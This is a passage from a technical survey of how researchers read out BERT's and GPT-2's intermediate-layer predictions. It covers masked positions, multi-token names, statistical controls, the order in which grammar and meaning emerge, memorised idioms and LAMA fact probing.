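Early states can differ from last-layer states in the same ways for every text, and the head turns this shared difference into high scores for the same tokens each time. "Fellowship" and "seniors", which appeared in BERT's raw readouts for unrelated sentences, look like examples, although there is no comparable measurement for BERT. A simple precaution is to collect readouts for a few hundred unrelated sentences, count which tokens recur at each layer, and discount them.

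### Masked and visible positions

The hidden states at masked positions partly occupy dimensions of their own. Meng and colleagues ran five million tokens of text through the 12-layer RoBERTa twice, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once intact. For each layer, they counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variation among the states. The states from the intact text generally required fewer directions, and the gap was larger in the deeper layers. They conclude that the model reserves some dimensions for [MASK] and doesn't use them when the input contains only real tokens.

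They also prove that, at some layer, the masked states can't all lie in the span of the visible states. The proof considers only attention, not feed-forward networks or residual connections. The counts are evidence that masked states vary a lot along directions in which visible states vary little, though visible states need not be exactly zero there.

Another experiment suggests that the reserved dimensions matter in practice. Meng and colleagues trained an encoder that never receives [MASK] and had a small additional network fill in the blanks. The encoder averaged 86.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 85.2 for ordinary training.

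Comparing the readouts at a blank and at a visible word therefore means comparing vectors from partly different regions, using a head fitted mainly to the blank's region. If a word appears in the readout at the blank but not at the visible position, the visible state may still contain the same information in a direction that the head doesn't use for that word. Fitted projections have the same limitation. Yom Din and colleagues fitted their BERT matrices only at masked positions, so there is no reason to expect them to work well elsewhere.

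The hidden states of masked and visible tokens have a good deal in common. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) describes a classifier trained on visible tokens' states to identify which object each token belonged to. When the researchers applied it unchanged to masked tokens, it was more accurate at deeper layers. This is consistent with the RoBERTa result, because masked states can share some directions with visible states and also have directions that visible states lack. Anyone comparing readouts of a particular property should first test whether that property is in the shared directions.

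### When the readout repeats the input

At an unmasked position, the readout is often just the input word. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave BERT and its relative ALBERT unmasked sentences and applied the models' own heads to every layer. In most of the models, the top token at the intermediate layers was the input token more than 80% of the time. The readouts at layers 8 and 9 reproduced the test sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" in full. At layer 12, the last, most of the sentence was still a copy, but "bittersweet" had become "sadseet", so the context had some influence there.

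These results help explain why raw projection fails at blanks. In the 12-layer BERT, the head can evidently decode many early states when they contain a token that entered through the embedding table, but a blank has no such token. The 24-layer BERT was the exception in Kao and colleagues' experiment, with much lower accuracy in the early layers. Yom Din and colleagues reported near-zero precision at blanks for the same model, so its head seems to decode early layers badly both at blanks and at positions with a visible token. Both sizes of BERT have residual connections and layer normalisation, so Kao and colleagues doubt that these features alone explain the copying.

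Some copying is expected because BERT was trained to predict the original token even at some positions where the input left it unchanged. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained transformers on several tasks and estimated how much information each state contains about its input token. In the masked language models, this information declined through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. Voita et al. call these phases context encoding and token reconstruction, and suggest that the recovered information comes from the other tokens in the sentence.

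A repeated word in a late readout may therefore be partly a prediction from context. The earlier decline is also compatible with the accurate copying in the middle layers, because a token can lose some of its lead and still rank first.

Replacing a visible word with a different one can show whether the readout at that position repeats the input or draws on the context. Voita and colleagues replaced words with random tokens and found that information about the input token fell with depth while information about the correct token rose. The same replacement can be used to test readouts. If BERT receives "my dog is apple" and the readout at the last word is "apple", the readout repeats the input. If it is "hairy" or another suitable adjective, it must have come from the context.

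### Names and ideas without a token

A readout can't rank a name that isn't in the vocabulary. *BEAR* (2024), a framework for testing factual knowledge, points out that a case-sensitive version of BERT splits "Togo" into "To" and "##go". The version that ignores case has "togo" as a single token. With the case-sensitive version, "Togo" can't appear at any rank in the readout for "Lomé is the capital of [MASK]." "To" might appear, but it could equally be the ordinary word, and it makes a poor filler because "##go" doesn't follow. Countries with their own token will fill the top of the list whether or not the state encodes Togo.

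RoBERTa's tokeniser splits 88% of country names into several tokens, according to *BEAR*. Many studies of stored facts avoid such splits by keeping only facts whose answer is a single token. For the relation linking an entity to its language, that rule discards 45% of the facts for RoBERTa and 31% for the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (2022) notes that names split into several tokens tend to belong to rarer entities. Single-token tests therefore over-represent well-known names, on which models are probably more accurate.

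One remedy is to provide more blanks. *X-FACTR* (2020) extended factual queries to answers of several tokens. *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) scores a candidate of l tokens by giving the model l blanks and averaging the log probabilities of the pieces:

score = (1/l) Σ log p(piece i at blank i)

In multilingual BERT, "Hamburg" is one token, but the French "Hambourg" is "Ham" plus "##bourg". If these pieces have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the name's score is their average log probability, (ln 0.2 + ln 0.5)/2, or about −1.15, the same as a single token with probability 0.32. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.1, so averaging gives names split into several tokens a higher score than multiplying would.

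The model also fills each blank separately. If it gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" equal probability, all four tokens get a probability of 0.5, and "New Angeles" scores as high as either real city. This won't mislead a researcher who names the candidates in advance, but it might mislead one who reads off the top token at each blank.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, propose a way to search without a fixed list of candidates. They treat the top tokens of an ordinary readout as possible first pieces of a longer name, use these and the prompt to generate candidates, and compare a representation of each candidate with the original hidden state. On 2,400 fill-in questions that required several steps of reasoning, the right concept was among the top ten in 36.6% or 54.5% of cases, depending on the underlying lens, compared with 21.7% for a template-based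 method. The tests covered five large language models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, but not BERT. Because the prompt is also used to generate candidates, a plausible name may be on the list partly because of the prompt, although its score depends on the hidden state.

Other content can't be named by any word or phrase. A state might encode that the subject is plural, or that a word is inside a quotation, and the readout would show this only indirectly, for example as a higher share of plural nouns. Most of this information is still in the full set of logits, but a reader who looks only at the top 20 loses it. BERT computes its 30,522 logits from a normalised vector of 768 numbers, and unless the embedding table has redundant columns, the reader could recover that vector from the logits.

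The top 20 tokens are less than 0.1% of the vocabulary. If a change in the sentence moves "surgery" from rank 15,000 to rank 200, the state carries something related to surgery, but the top-20 list doesn't show it.

### Finding meaning in a list of twenty words

People easily find connections between words. Suppose a reader would accept 2% of the vocabulary, or about 600 tokens, as related to a given sentence. A random list of 20 tokens has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, chance of containing at least one of them. The smaller BERT has 13 states at each position, so a reader who looks at 20 tokens for each state sees 260. If those were independent random draws, at least one related token would turn up more than 99% of the time. The reader could easily report the layer where it appeared as the layer where the concept emerges.

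Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) measured this tendency in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They projected vectors from the feed-forward networks of two left-to-right models, GPT-2 and WikiLM, into the vocabulary, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. The students assigned 37% of the tokens to a pattern in GPT-2 and 55.1% in WikiLM. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, they assigned 16% and 22.7%, more than 40% of the rates for the real vectors.

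The real vectors did contain something extra, and how much depended heavily on the type of pattern. In GPT-2, the students assigned 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens to patterns of meaning, compared with 4% for random vectors. In WikiLM's random vectors, they found no patterns of meaning or grammar, only groups of names.

Random vectors can produce lists of related words because the head's table is organised. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analysed only the output tables of three language models, without giving the models any text. Singular value decomposition splits a table into directions, ordered by how much of its content each accounts for. For some directions, the top 20 tokens form obvious groups. They include "VALID", "RESULT" and "REQUIRED" for one direction in GPT-OSS-120B, and "Ironically", "obviously" and "needlessly" for one in Gemma-2-2B. A hidden state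 with a large component along such a direction will raise the scores of the whole group, so a list of related words is only weak evidence that the state encodes their common theme.

### Controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a general case for controls. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT with random weights. Some components of its states correlated with sentiment across 300 film-review sentences at the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove that result, but the paper warns that other spurious findings are large enough to survive the correction, and that only a comparison with a randomised network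 exposes them.

Several controls work well for readouts:

- Shuffle the inputs, so that each readout is next to a different sentence from the same data set, and have people rate how well they match without knowing which pairs are real. If the wrong pairs get similar ratings, the words aren't specific to the sentence.
- Project random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real states. Rotating the real states at random is another option, and it preserves the distances between them. Patterns that remain after either change come from the head.
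- Give the layers random weights but keep the trained embedding table and head. In a completely untrained model, related words have no reason to lie close together in the table, so its readouts would look like noise and make almost any trained model look good. With the trained table in place, an echo at visible positions can survive, which shows how much of the readout needs no learned processing.
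- Choose the target words before looking at any readout. Record their ranks at each layer, along with the ranks of equally common words that don't fit the sentence.

To test whether a readout depends on the hidden state without retraining the model, a researcher can pick a target word and compare its rank for the real sentence with its ranks for 20 swapped ones. If the real sentence gives the best rank of all 21, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%. Checking all 13 states requires a stricter threshold of 5% divided by 13, or about 0.4%, which takes at least 259 swapped sentences to reach. If the researcher chooses both the word and the layer in advance, 20 swapped sentences are enough.

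## Do grammar and meaning become readable at different layers?

In the sentence "they fixed my [MASK] doors", a good guess has to be the kind of word that can stand between "my" and "doors" (syntax), and it should name something that has doors (semantics). By 2019, several teams had trained classifiers on hidden states and reported that the layers where syntax was easiest to find were lower than those where semantics was easiest to find. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT’s Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, checked whether BERT's own word predictions show the same order.

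### Matching the word or only its class

They used STREUSLE, a corpus of English web reviews with 3,813 sentences and 55,590 tokens. They masked one token at a time, ran the 12-layer BERT, and applied a raw projection to the blank's state at every layer. Counting the input sum, this gave 13 readouts per token, or 722,670 in all. They kept only the top token of each readout, put it in the blank, and used the automatic tagger Stanza to label its part of speech.

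The top token scores a word match if it is the original word, and a part-of-speech match if it has the same part of speech as the original. The original word in the example is "garage", so "car" matches only the part of speech and "own" matches neither. The part-of-speech match is used to measure syntactic fit, and the word match semantic fit. The word match is a strict measure of meaning, since "car" scores zero even though "car doors" makes sense.

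| Layer | Top five tokens for "they fixed my [MASK] doors" |
|---|---|
| 3 | own, new, prison, personal, old |
| 6 | own, private, bedroom, parking, damn |
| 12 | car, garage, front, apartment, bedroom |

These lists make more sense than the early readouts from the 24-layer BERT, but Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge that the head may still decode the lower layers badly.

Over the whole corpus, class matches rose quickly in the lower layers and levelled off from the middle onwards. Word matches rose almost steadily to the top. The share of top tokens with the right class but the wrong word peaked at around layers 5 and 6. To summarise each curve, the researchers computed an expected layer:

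expected layer = Σ l·Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Here Δ(l) is the change in the score between layer l − 1 and layer l. If a score gains 10 points at layer 1, 20 at layer 2 and 10 at layer 3, its expected layer is 2. Equal gains at all 12 layers would give 6.5. The expected layer was 3.68 for class matches and 5.22 for word matches.

### Differences between word classes

The gap of about one and a half layers is small compared with the differences between word classes. The table gives expected layers for all tokens of a class and for those inside multiword expressions, such as idioms and noun compounds.

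| Class of the original word | Class match | Word match | Class match, multiword | Word match, multiword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles ("not", "to") | 1.80 | 2.08 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Determiners ("the") | 2.16 | 3.11 | 2.54 | 3.43 |
| Prepositions | 3.16 | 5.01 | 3.52 | 5.18 |
| Coordinating conjunctions ("and") | 5.48 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 4.74 |
| Verbs | 3.96 | 6.73 | 3.68 | 6.38 |
| Pronouns | 3.91 | 6.76 | 4.61 | 5.96 |
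| Nouns | 3.98 | 7.53 | 4.48 | 6.99 |
| Proper nouns | 6.68 | 8.05 | 6.11 | 7.88 |

Aoyama and Schneider suggest that these differences depend on the number of plausible candidates. English has few determiners and thousands of nouns, so there are fewer alternatives to the right determiner. Pronouns don't fit this explanation well, because there are few of them and they still become readable late. The researchers considered subject–verb agreement as the cause, but that should help with subjects like "we", and object forms like "us" came later (layer 8.19, against 6.34 for subject forms). They then considered the distance to the person the pronoun refers to. In one review, "us" became the top prediction only at layer 11, although "our" and "we" both appeared nearby, so distance can't fully explain the delay either.

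The number of words in a class may also be the wrong thing to count. In "made [MASK] feel secure", "him", "me", "her", "them" and "us" are all equally grammatical, and only the story can be used to tell which is right. Where a conjunction is the right answer, a comma or a full stop could also fit.

Multiword expressions offer a test because they presumably leave fewer options for the blank. If the hypothesis is right, word matches should appear earlier inside these expressions, and they did in 10 of the 14 classes the researchers tabulated. This is weak support, because 14 coin tosses give ten or more heads about 9% of the time. Some of the effect could also come from phrases BERT has memorised.

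By contrast, class matches came later in 9 of the 14 classes. Aoyama and Schneider suggest that the grammar of a compound such as "garage doors" becomes clear only once some of its meaning is available. After "my", an adjective is the obvious guess, and only the meaning of "doors" makes a noun likely. Adjectives were indeed the most common wrong class for these nouns from layer 2 to layer 12. The researchers call their explanations highly speculative and ask for more controlled experiments.

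### Is a coarse guess simply easier?

A hidden state might be readable as a noun at an earlier layer than as "garage" even if BERT has no separate grammatical stage, because thousands of tokens are nouns and only one is "garage".

One version of this objection fails on the arithmetic. Let p be the share of word matches at a layer, and suppose that wrong guesses land in the right class by luck, at the same rate b in every layer. Then

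class match = p + (1 − p)·b = b + (1 − b)·p

If b were constant, every gain in p would raise class matches by 1 − b times as much. That factor cancels in the formula for the expected layer, so both scores would have the same expected layer. The expected layers actually differ, so BERT's wrong guesses became grammatically better with depth. The peak at layers 5 and 6 supports this, because with a constant b, wrong words in the right class could only become a smaller share of all guesses as p rose. Class matches came earlier in all 14 classes, so the gap doesn't come from mixing easy and hard classes.

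Stanza tags the guess inside the sentence, so it may tag a nonsensical token as a noun just because a noun would fit there. This would inflate b, but because of the same cancellation, it would shift the expected layer only if the inflation changed with depth.

A better version of the objection is that the top token alone can show a word's class before the word itself, even when evidence for both builds at a constant rate from layer 1. Suppose "own" has a logit of 2 at every layer, while "car" starts at 1 and "garage" at 0. Each layer adds 1/3 to both nouns because the slot suits a noun, and another 1/6 to "garage" because of its meaning. At layer 4 the logits are 2 for "own", 2.33 for "car" and 2 for "garage", so a noun leads for the first time. "Garage" takes the lead at layer 7, with 3.5 against 3.33 for "car". The top token is therefore a noun three layers before it is "garage".

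The expected layer thus reflects when there is enough evidence to make the right answer the top prediction. A word class needs less evidence than an exact word because any word in the class counts as correct. The results by word class are consistent with this explanation. The exact determiner became readable at layer 3.11 on average, before the fact that a noun was missing (3.98). But choosing a determiner is largely a matter of grammar, so this comparison doesn't refute the idea that grammar becomes readable before meaning.

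Left-to-right models show a similar spread. Using a tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that determiners first became the top prediction at around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20. They attribute this to the models using less depth for easier predictions. But if "the" is the default guess in early layers, it will rank first early whenever the final answer is "the", even if those layers contain no information about the sentence. Gupta and colleagues found similar results when they recorded the last time a token rose to the top, but a default that stays there would produce the same pattern. Counting how often an early "the" turns out to be wrong would help distinguish the two explanations.

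A fairer comparison would give grammar and meaning the same number of options. A researcher could compare the logits of "is" and "are" at some blanks and of "hot" and "cold" at others, using pairs of sentences in which the right answer switches. The head's bias toward the more common word would then cancel out within each pair, and other words would not affect the result.

### What a trained classifier adds and what it risks

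A probe is a classifier trained on hidden states. Aoyama and Schneider call their method "probe-less" because they don't train anything for individual properties. They use the word that BERT's own prediction head ranks first as their evidence.

The study they set out to replicate, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), did train probes. These were classifiers trained on a frozen BERT's vectors for eight tasks, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Each classifier received only the vectors of the words in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. For each layer, Tenney and colleagues trained a classifier on that layer and all earlier ones, and measured how much the extra layer improved the results. Parts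 of speech became readable first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles and coreference.

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a check in which each word gets an arbitrary label, such as 7 for every "garage" and 2 for every "the". A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so its accuracy on the real task should count only to the extent that it exceeds its accuracy on the arbitrary one. This check is imperfect because accuracy on the arbitrary labels depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights.

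A readout through BERT's own head avoids the problem, because the head isn't trained to label parts of speech, but it can reveal only properties that affect which word fills a blank. In one of Tenney and colleagues' examples, "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, then as an organisation (the sports team) once the semantic role was clear. Masking "toronto" would remove the word whose interpretation changed. A probe can also pick up information in directions that the head doesn't use.

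The two methods measure slightly different things, which weakens the claim of a replication. A part-of-speech probe reads the state of a visible word, and most words, like "garage", have a usual class. Tenney and colleagues found 89% of these tags already correct at layer 0, before any attention. At a blank, layer 0 contains nothing about the missing word, so the model must infer its part of speech from the surrounding words.

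*Reconstruction Probing* (Kim, Khilnani and colleagues, 2022) also relies on a masked model's own predictions. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to a sentence's tokens when given one token's contextual vector with those it assigns without context. Probabilities show gradual changes that a count of top tokens misses.

The order found with probes has a problem similar to the easy-guess problem, because a task may look "higher" when its examples span longer distances, whether it concerns grammar or meaning. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced Tenney and colleagues' results but disputed the interpretation. They grouped the test examples by context length, the distance between the first and last token that the task concerns. At every length, grammatical relations had a lower expected layer than the labelling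 of names. But the order reversed when they compared relations spanning nine or more tokens with names spanning three to five. By varying context length alone, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, compared tasks of the same form, testing words used as their most common part of speech and words used as an unusual one, which should need more context. Across BERT models for seven languages, probe accuracy peaked at layer 3.6 on average for the common tags and 6.1 for the unusual ones. But the largest gain from a single layer came later for the common tags, at 2.3, than for the unusual ones, at 1.3. The first three layers accounted for about three quarters of the total gain for both, and the patterns varied from model to model. The best layer for reading a property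 can therefore be well above the layer that contributed most to it.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes the emerging consensus as syntax being encoded in earlier layers than semantics, but its own geometric measurements only partially confirm that order.

### Losing a token and rebuilding it

Voita and colleagues found that hidden states at visible positions lose information about the token's identity and later recover it. The states in between are more general and less tied to one word, which suggests why a general guess might come before an exact one.

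Their model had six layers, and they measured the loss without using its head. They collected the states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at five million places in the text and sorted each layer's states into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors. They then computed the mutual information between token and cluster:

I = Σ p(t, c)·log [p(t, c) / (p(t)·p(c))]

The sum runs over all tokens t and clusters c. With two equally common words, I is 1 bit if no cluster contains both. It falls to about 0.53 bits if a tenth of each cluster belongs to the other word, and to zero if the clusters are evenly mixed. Such estimates are unreliable for long vectors, so the team also counted how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, and the curve looked very similar.

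Aoyama and Schneider's blanks have no input word to lose, so only the rebuilding could apply to them. A plot of states for "is", "are", "was" and "were" shows something like this rebuilding, with the masked states starting as a separate cluster in the first layer and dividing among the four words in deeper layers. Voita and colleagues also found that similarity between states depended less on detailed grammatical labels in the top layers. Class matches at BERT's blanks did not fall in those layers, but whenever the top-ranked word is the exact word, it also counts as a class match.

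The timing fits less well. The smaller model's top two of six layers correspond to layers 9 to 12 in BERT. If all the gains in word matches were spread evenly over those layers, the expected layer would be 10.5. It was 5.22 overall and 7.53 for nouns, so BERT identified many missing words well before the stage where the smaller model recovered its visible ones.

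## What do the readouts show about memorised phrases and facts?

A model can fill the blank in "they fixed my [MASK] doors" from grammar and a rough idea of what has doors. But nothing about thinking or being outside suggests a box, so a model that completes "think outside the [MASK]" with "box" has very probably stored the phrase from its training text. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues used phrases like this in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) to find the layers at which a stored word becomes readable.

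### Which phrases count as memorised?

Haviv and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on the model under study, so they set two criteria for the text itself:

- The last word is the only correct continuation, whatever text surrounds the phrase.
- This holds only for the complete phrase. If part of it changes or disappears, other words become possible.

"Crying over spilt milk" meets both criteria. A model that relied on general knowledge could predict any liquid, and neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" suggests "milk" by itself. "It's raining cats and dogs" fails the second criterion because "cats" alone suggests "dogs".

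The team collected English idioms from three datasets and a website, then removed 55.7% of them. Most of the rejected idioms had fewer than four words, like "break a leg", which could also end in "window" or "promise". The team also dropped an idiom if at least three of four language models could predict its last word from a fragment of the idiom, or if that word was too close in meaning to an earlier word in it. This left 814 idioms, including "make a mountain out of a molehill".

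Each model received the idioms without their last word. BERT's input ended with [MASK] and a full stop. An idiom counted as memorised for a model if the model's top token was the missing word. The 12-layer BERT correctly completed 230 idioms (28.3%) and the 24-layer BERT 305 (37.5%), while the medium and large GPT-2 completed 364 and 392.

These figures may understate what BERT has stored. When a tokeniser splits the last word, the first piece counts as a hit. But a piece like "To" from "Togo" is a poor filler for BERT's single blank, whereas GPT-2 can go on to produce the remaining pieces.

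### Rank first, probability later

For each idiom, Haviv and colleagues recorded the rank and probability of the model's final prediction in the readout at each layer. They did the same for idioms that the model got wrong and for Wikipedia snippets of similar length. The tracked word always ranks first at the last layer, because it is the word the model finally predicted.

For memorised idioms, the word first rises in the ranking while its probability stays close to zero. In the large GPT-2, which has 36 layers, this phase lasts until about layer 20, with the probability below 0.1. The probability then rises steeply and ends above 0.6 in all four models, compared with about 0.2 for the other texts, where the two phases are less distinct. The team calls the phases candidate promotion and confidence boosting, and concludes that the model retrieves memorised information in its early layers,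 although "early" here covers more than half of the layers in the large GPT-2.

Two phases can also appear when nothing changes from one layer to the next. Suppose that 30,000 other tokens have logits spread in a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that each of 12 layers adds exactly 1 to the logit of "box":

| Layer | Logit of "box" | Tokens ranked above it | Probability of "box" |
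|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15,000 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 2 | about 680 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 4 | about 1 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.77 |

The rank barely changes after layer 4, and nearly all of the increase in probability comes after layer 8. If each layer added 0.78 instead, "box" would still rank first from around layer 5 but end with a probability of about 0.2, making the second phase much less visible. The difference between memorised idioms and other text could therefore come entirely from how confident the model is at the end.

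A better comparison would use blanks that BERT fills just as confidently without having memorised the phrase, as in "Anna bought a lamp. The thing Anna bought was a [MASK]." If the curves still differed, that would be evidence about the effect of memorisation.

The team also trained a simple classifier to tell memorised idioms from the others using the recorded ranks and probabilities. Its accuracy was between 77% and 85%, depending on the model, and guessing would give 50%. These are the results for BERT:

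| Information given to the classifier | 12-layer BERT | 24-layer BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at all layers | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| Ranks at all layers | 73.3% | 64.5% |
| Probabilities and ranks | 82.7% | 76.9% |
| Probability at the last layer only | 77.7% | 74.2% |

Most of the accuracy comes from the last layer's probability, which requires no intermediate readout. The other layers' probabilities add 6.5 percentage points in the smaller BERT and 3.4 in the larger, where the gain is within the variation between test splits. Adding the ranks as well slightly lowers accuracy, and Haviv and colleagues suspect that the ranks contain little meaningful information.

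### Are BERT's early ranks meaningful?

The study describes its readout as softmax(E·h), the hidden state multiplied by the embedding table. For BERT, this formula leaves out the dense layer, GELU and layer normalisation, which the model needs even at its last layer, though the formula may be shorthand for the full head. Either way, the readout is a raw projection, which Yom Din and colleagues found almost uninformative in the first ten layers of the 24-layer BERT.

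The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Haviv and colleagues followed one word through the whole ranking, whereas Yom Din and colleagues scored only the top token of each readout, so "box" could climb from rank 9,000 to rank 400 without affecting precision. Even when "box" climbs, later layers may only be converting an answer that was already there, as with "Paris" in the rotated toy model, rather than retrieving it.

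The first-layer ranks are an unreliable starting point. Common words start slightly nearer the top in the 12-layer BERT (a correlation of −0.19 between rank number and frequency) but slightly further down in the 24-layer BERT (+0.15). The 24-layer result is consistent with the odd tokens, such as "fellowship", in that model's early readouts.

Averaging also hides differences between idioms. In the medium GPT-2, the final word of a memorised idiom starts at an average rank of about 6,000, but grouping the idioms by their curves showed that 55% start near the top. If those ranks were close to zero, the rest would start at around 13,000 on average, so the mean curve describes hardly any idiom. Plotting the ranks on a logarithmic scale also makes the early differences between memorised idioms and other texts look smaller, especially in BERT.

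The gap in final probability doesn't depend on the early ranks, and the late rise in probability depends mainly on the upper layers, where the raw projection works better. But the early ranks are the study's only evidence that BERT retrieves idioms in its early layers, because its other evidence for early retrieval comes from GPT-2. Repeating the measurement with a fitted projection would be a simple way to check that claim.

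### Switching off feed-forward neurons

The other evidence comes from an intervention on GPT-2 medium. Each of its 24 feed-forward networks adds up 4,096 vectors, each weighted by the activation of one neuron. For 100 memorised idioms, Haviv and colleagues set neurons to zero in up to three consecutive layers, either the ten with the largest contributions or all the others.

With all but the top ten switched off, the share of changed predictions fell steeply over the first ten layers and slowly after that. In the upper layers, the intervention rarely changed the predicted word but reduced its probability by up to 33%. In layers 2 to 4, it pushed the correct word down by about 60 places. In the first layer, it changed every prediction and pushed the correct word down by more than 6,000 places.

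This test measures the model's output, so it avoids the problem of reading early states. It shows that GPT-2 needs its early feed-forward networks to complete idioms, but not that the idioms are stored there. Every later layer builds on the first layer's output, so damage there would probably disrupt the processing of any text. The team reports the test only for memorised idioms. Linking the early layers to memory in particular would require showing that the same damage changes fewer predictions for ordinary sentences.

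### The LAMA test of facts

Facts are harder to test than idioms, because a model can often guess them. The standard test for BERT is LAMA, introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). It turns a fact such as (Dante, born in, Florence) into the sentence "Dante was born in [MASK]" and counts the fact as known if the model ranks "Florence" first. All answers are single tokens, and the model chooses from about 21,000 candidates.

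LAMA has four parts. T-REx contains about 34,000 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations, such as capitals and official languages. Google-RE contains about 5,500 facts on where and when people were born and where they died. ConceptNet covers common sense, such as what ravens can do. The last part is 305 reworded questions from the reading test SQuAD. The 24-layer BERT got 32.3% right on T-REx, 10.5% on Google-RE, 19.2% on ConceptNet and 17.4% on the SQuAD questions.

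Some of these scores are less impressive next to a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation. This baseline gets 22.0% on T-REx overall. For relations in which both sides can have several partners, BERT scored 24.3% and the baseline 22.0%. For one-to-one relations such as capitals, BERT scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%, so this result is much stronger evidence that BERT has stored facts.

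### A new head for every layer

LAMA reads only the last layer. *BERTnesia* (Wallat, Singh and Anand, 2020; extended version 2021) applied it to every layer of the 12-layer BERT.

Instead of using the raw projection, they gave each layer its own copy of BERT's prediction head, with about 24 million parameters, and trained it to fill blanks in a two-million-token sample of Wikipedia while BERT stayed frozen. This method is more flexible than a fitted projection, which keeps the original head. Starting the new heads from random values made no significant difference in the early and middle layers, so the readouts there depend little on the original head.

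These heads were trained to predict the correct word, whereas a tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction. The heads could therefore have learned associations that BERT does not use.

The share of facts answered correctly rose steadily through the layers and grew fastest after layer 8. This fits poorly with the idea that BERT retrieves stored facts early, although a word can rank high long before it ranks first. Some answers were correct at an intermediate layer but wrong at the last. For "Rocky Balboa was born in [MASK]", "Philadelphia" ranked first at layer 10 but 26th at layer 12.

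| Part of LAMA | Correct at the last layer | Correct at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 29% | 34% |
| Google-RE | 10% | 15% |
| ConceptNet | 15% | 21% |
| SQuAD questions | 13% | 20% |

Wallat and colleagues write that BERT's last layer has "forgotten" about 18% of the knowledge found on T-REx and about 33% on the other parts. Both versions of the paper give a range of 17% to 60% for the contribution of intermediate layers, but the high end comes from models the team had retrained for other tasks, so it doesn't describe BERT itself.

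### Twelve tries at each question

The any-layer column gives BERT twelve tries at every question. The paper's formula for total knowledge is different, as it takes the highest score that any single layer achieves:

total = max over layers l of P@1(l)

If layer 10 yields the correct answers to questions A and B, and layer 12 to B and C, the formula gives two correct answers, while counting a hit at any layer gives three. BERT's average T-REx score is highest at the last layer, so the formula would give 29%. The published 34% almost certainly comes from counting hits at any layer, as the text describes.

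Lucky guesses could account for the extra five points. BERT's last layer misses 71% of T-REx questions, and an earlier layer gets about 7% of those right. If the 11 earlier layers guessed independently, each would need only a 0.7% chance of being right:

1 − (1 − 0.0066)¹¹ ≈ 0.07

Neighbouring layers usually give similar answers, so the layers amount to fewer than 11 separate guesses. If there were effectively only three, each would need a 2.4% chance of being right. That is still low for a model that usually names something of the right type, since always naming a relation's most common answer is right 22% of the time.

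This doesn't prove that the extra answers are luck. Wallat and colleagues could test whether they are by choosing the best layer for each relation on half of the facts and scoring that layer on the other half. They could also replace the person in each question with someone else and count how often any layer still produces the original answer.

Their count of relations mostly avoids this problem because it compares average scores over many facts. An intermediate layer did significantly better than the last layer for about three of the 41 relation types (7%), including "member of". The evidence that intermediate layers hold something extra is therefore stronger for these few relations than for individual facts.

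### Does a miss mean that BERT has forgotten?

In the last layer, "Philadelphia" ranks 26th, still ahead of more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, so the layer retains some information about the answer.

Near misses like this are common. In Petroni and colleagues' test, the correct answer was in BERT's top ten for about 60% of T-REx facts and in its top hundred for about 80%. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, "Rome" and "Florence" had the same log probability to one decimal place. BERT ranked "Rome" first, but the correct answer is Florence, so LAMA counts this as a miss. A tiny change between two layers could turn such a miss into a hit, or a hit into a miss.

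BERTnesia's results partly support this explanation. When the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was in the top ten, only 2% of relation types scored significantly better at an intermediate layer, instead of 7%. But with the top hundred, the figure was 7% again, so changes at the very top of the ranking can't explain every case.

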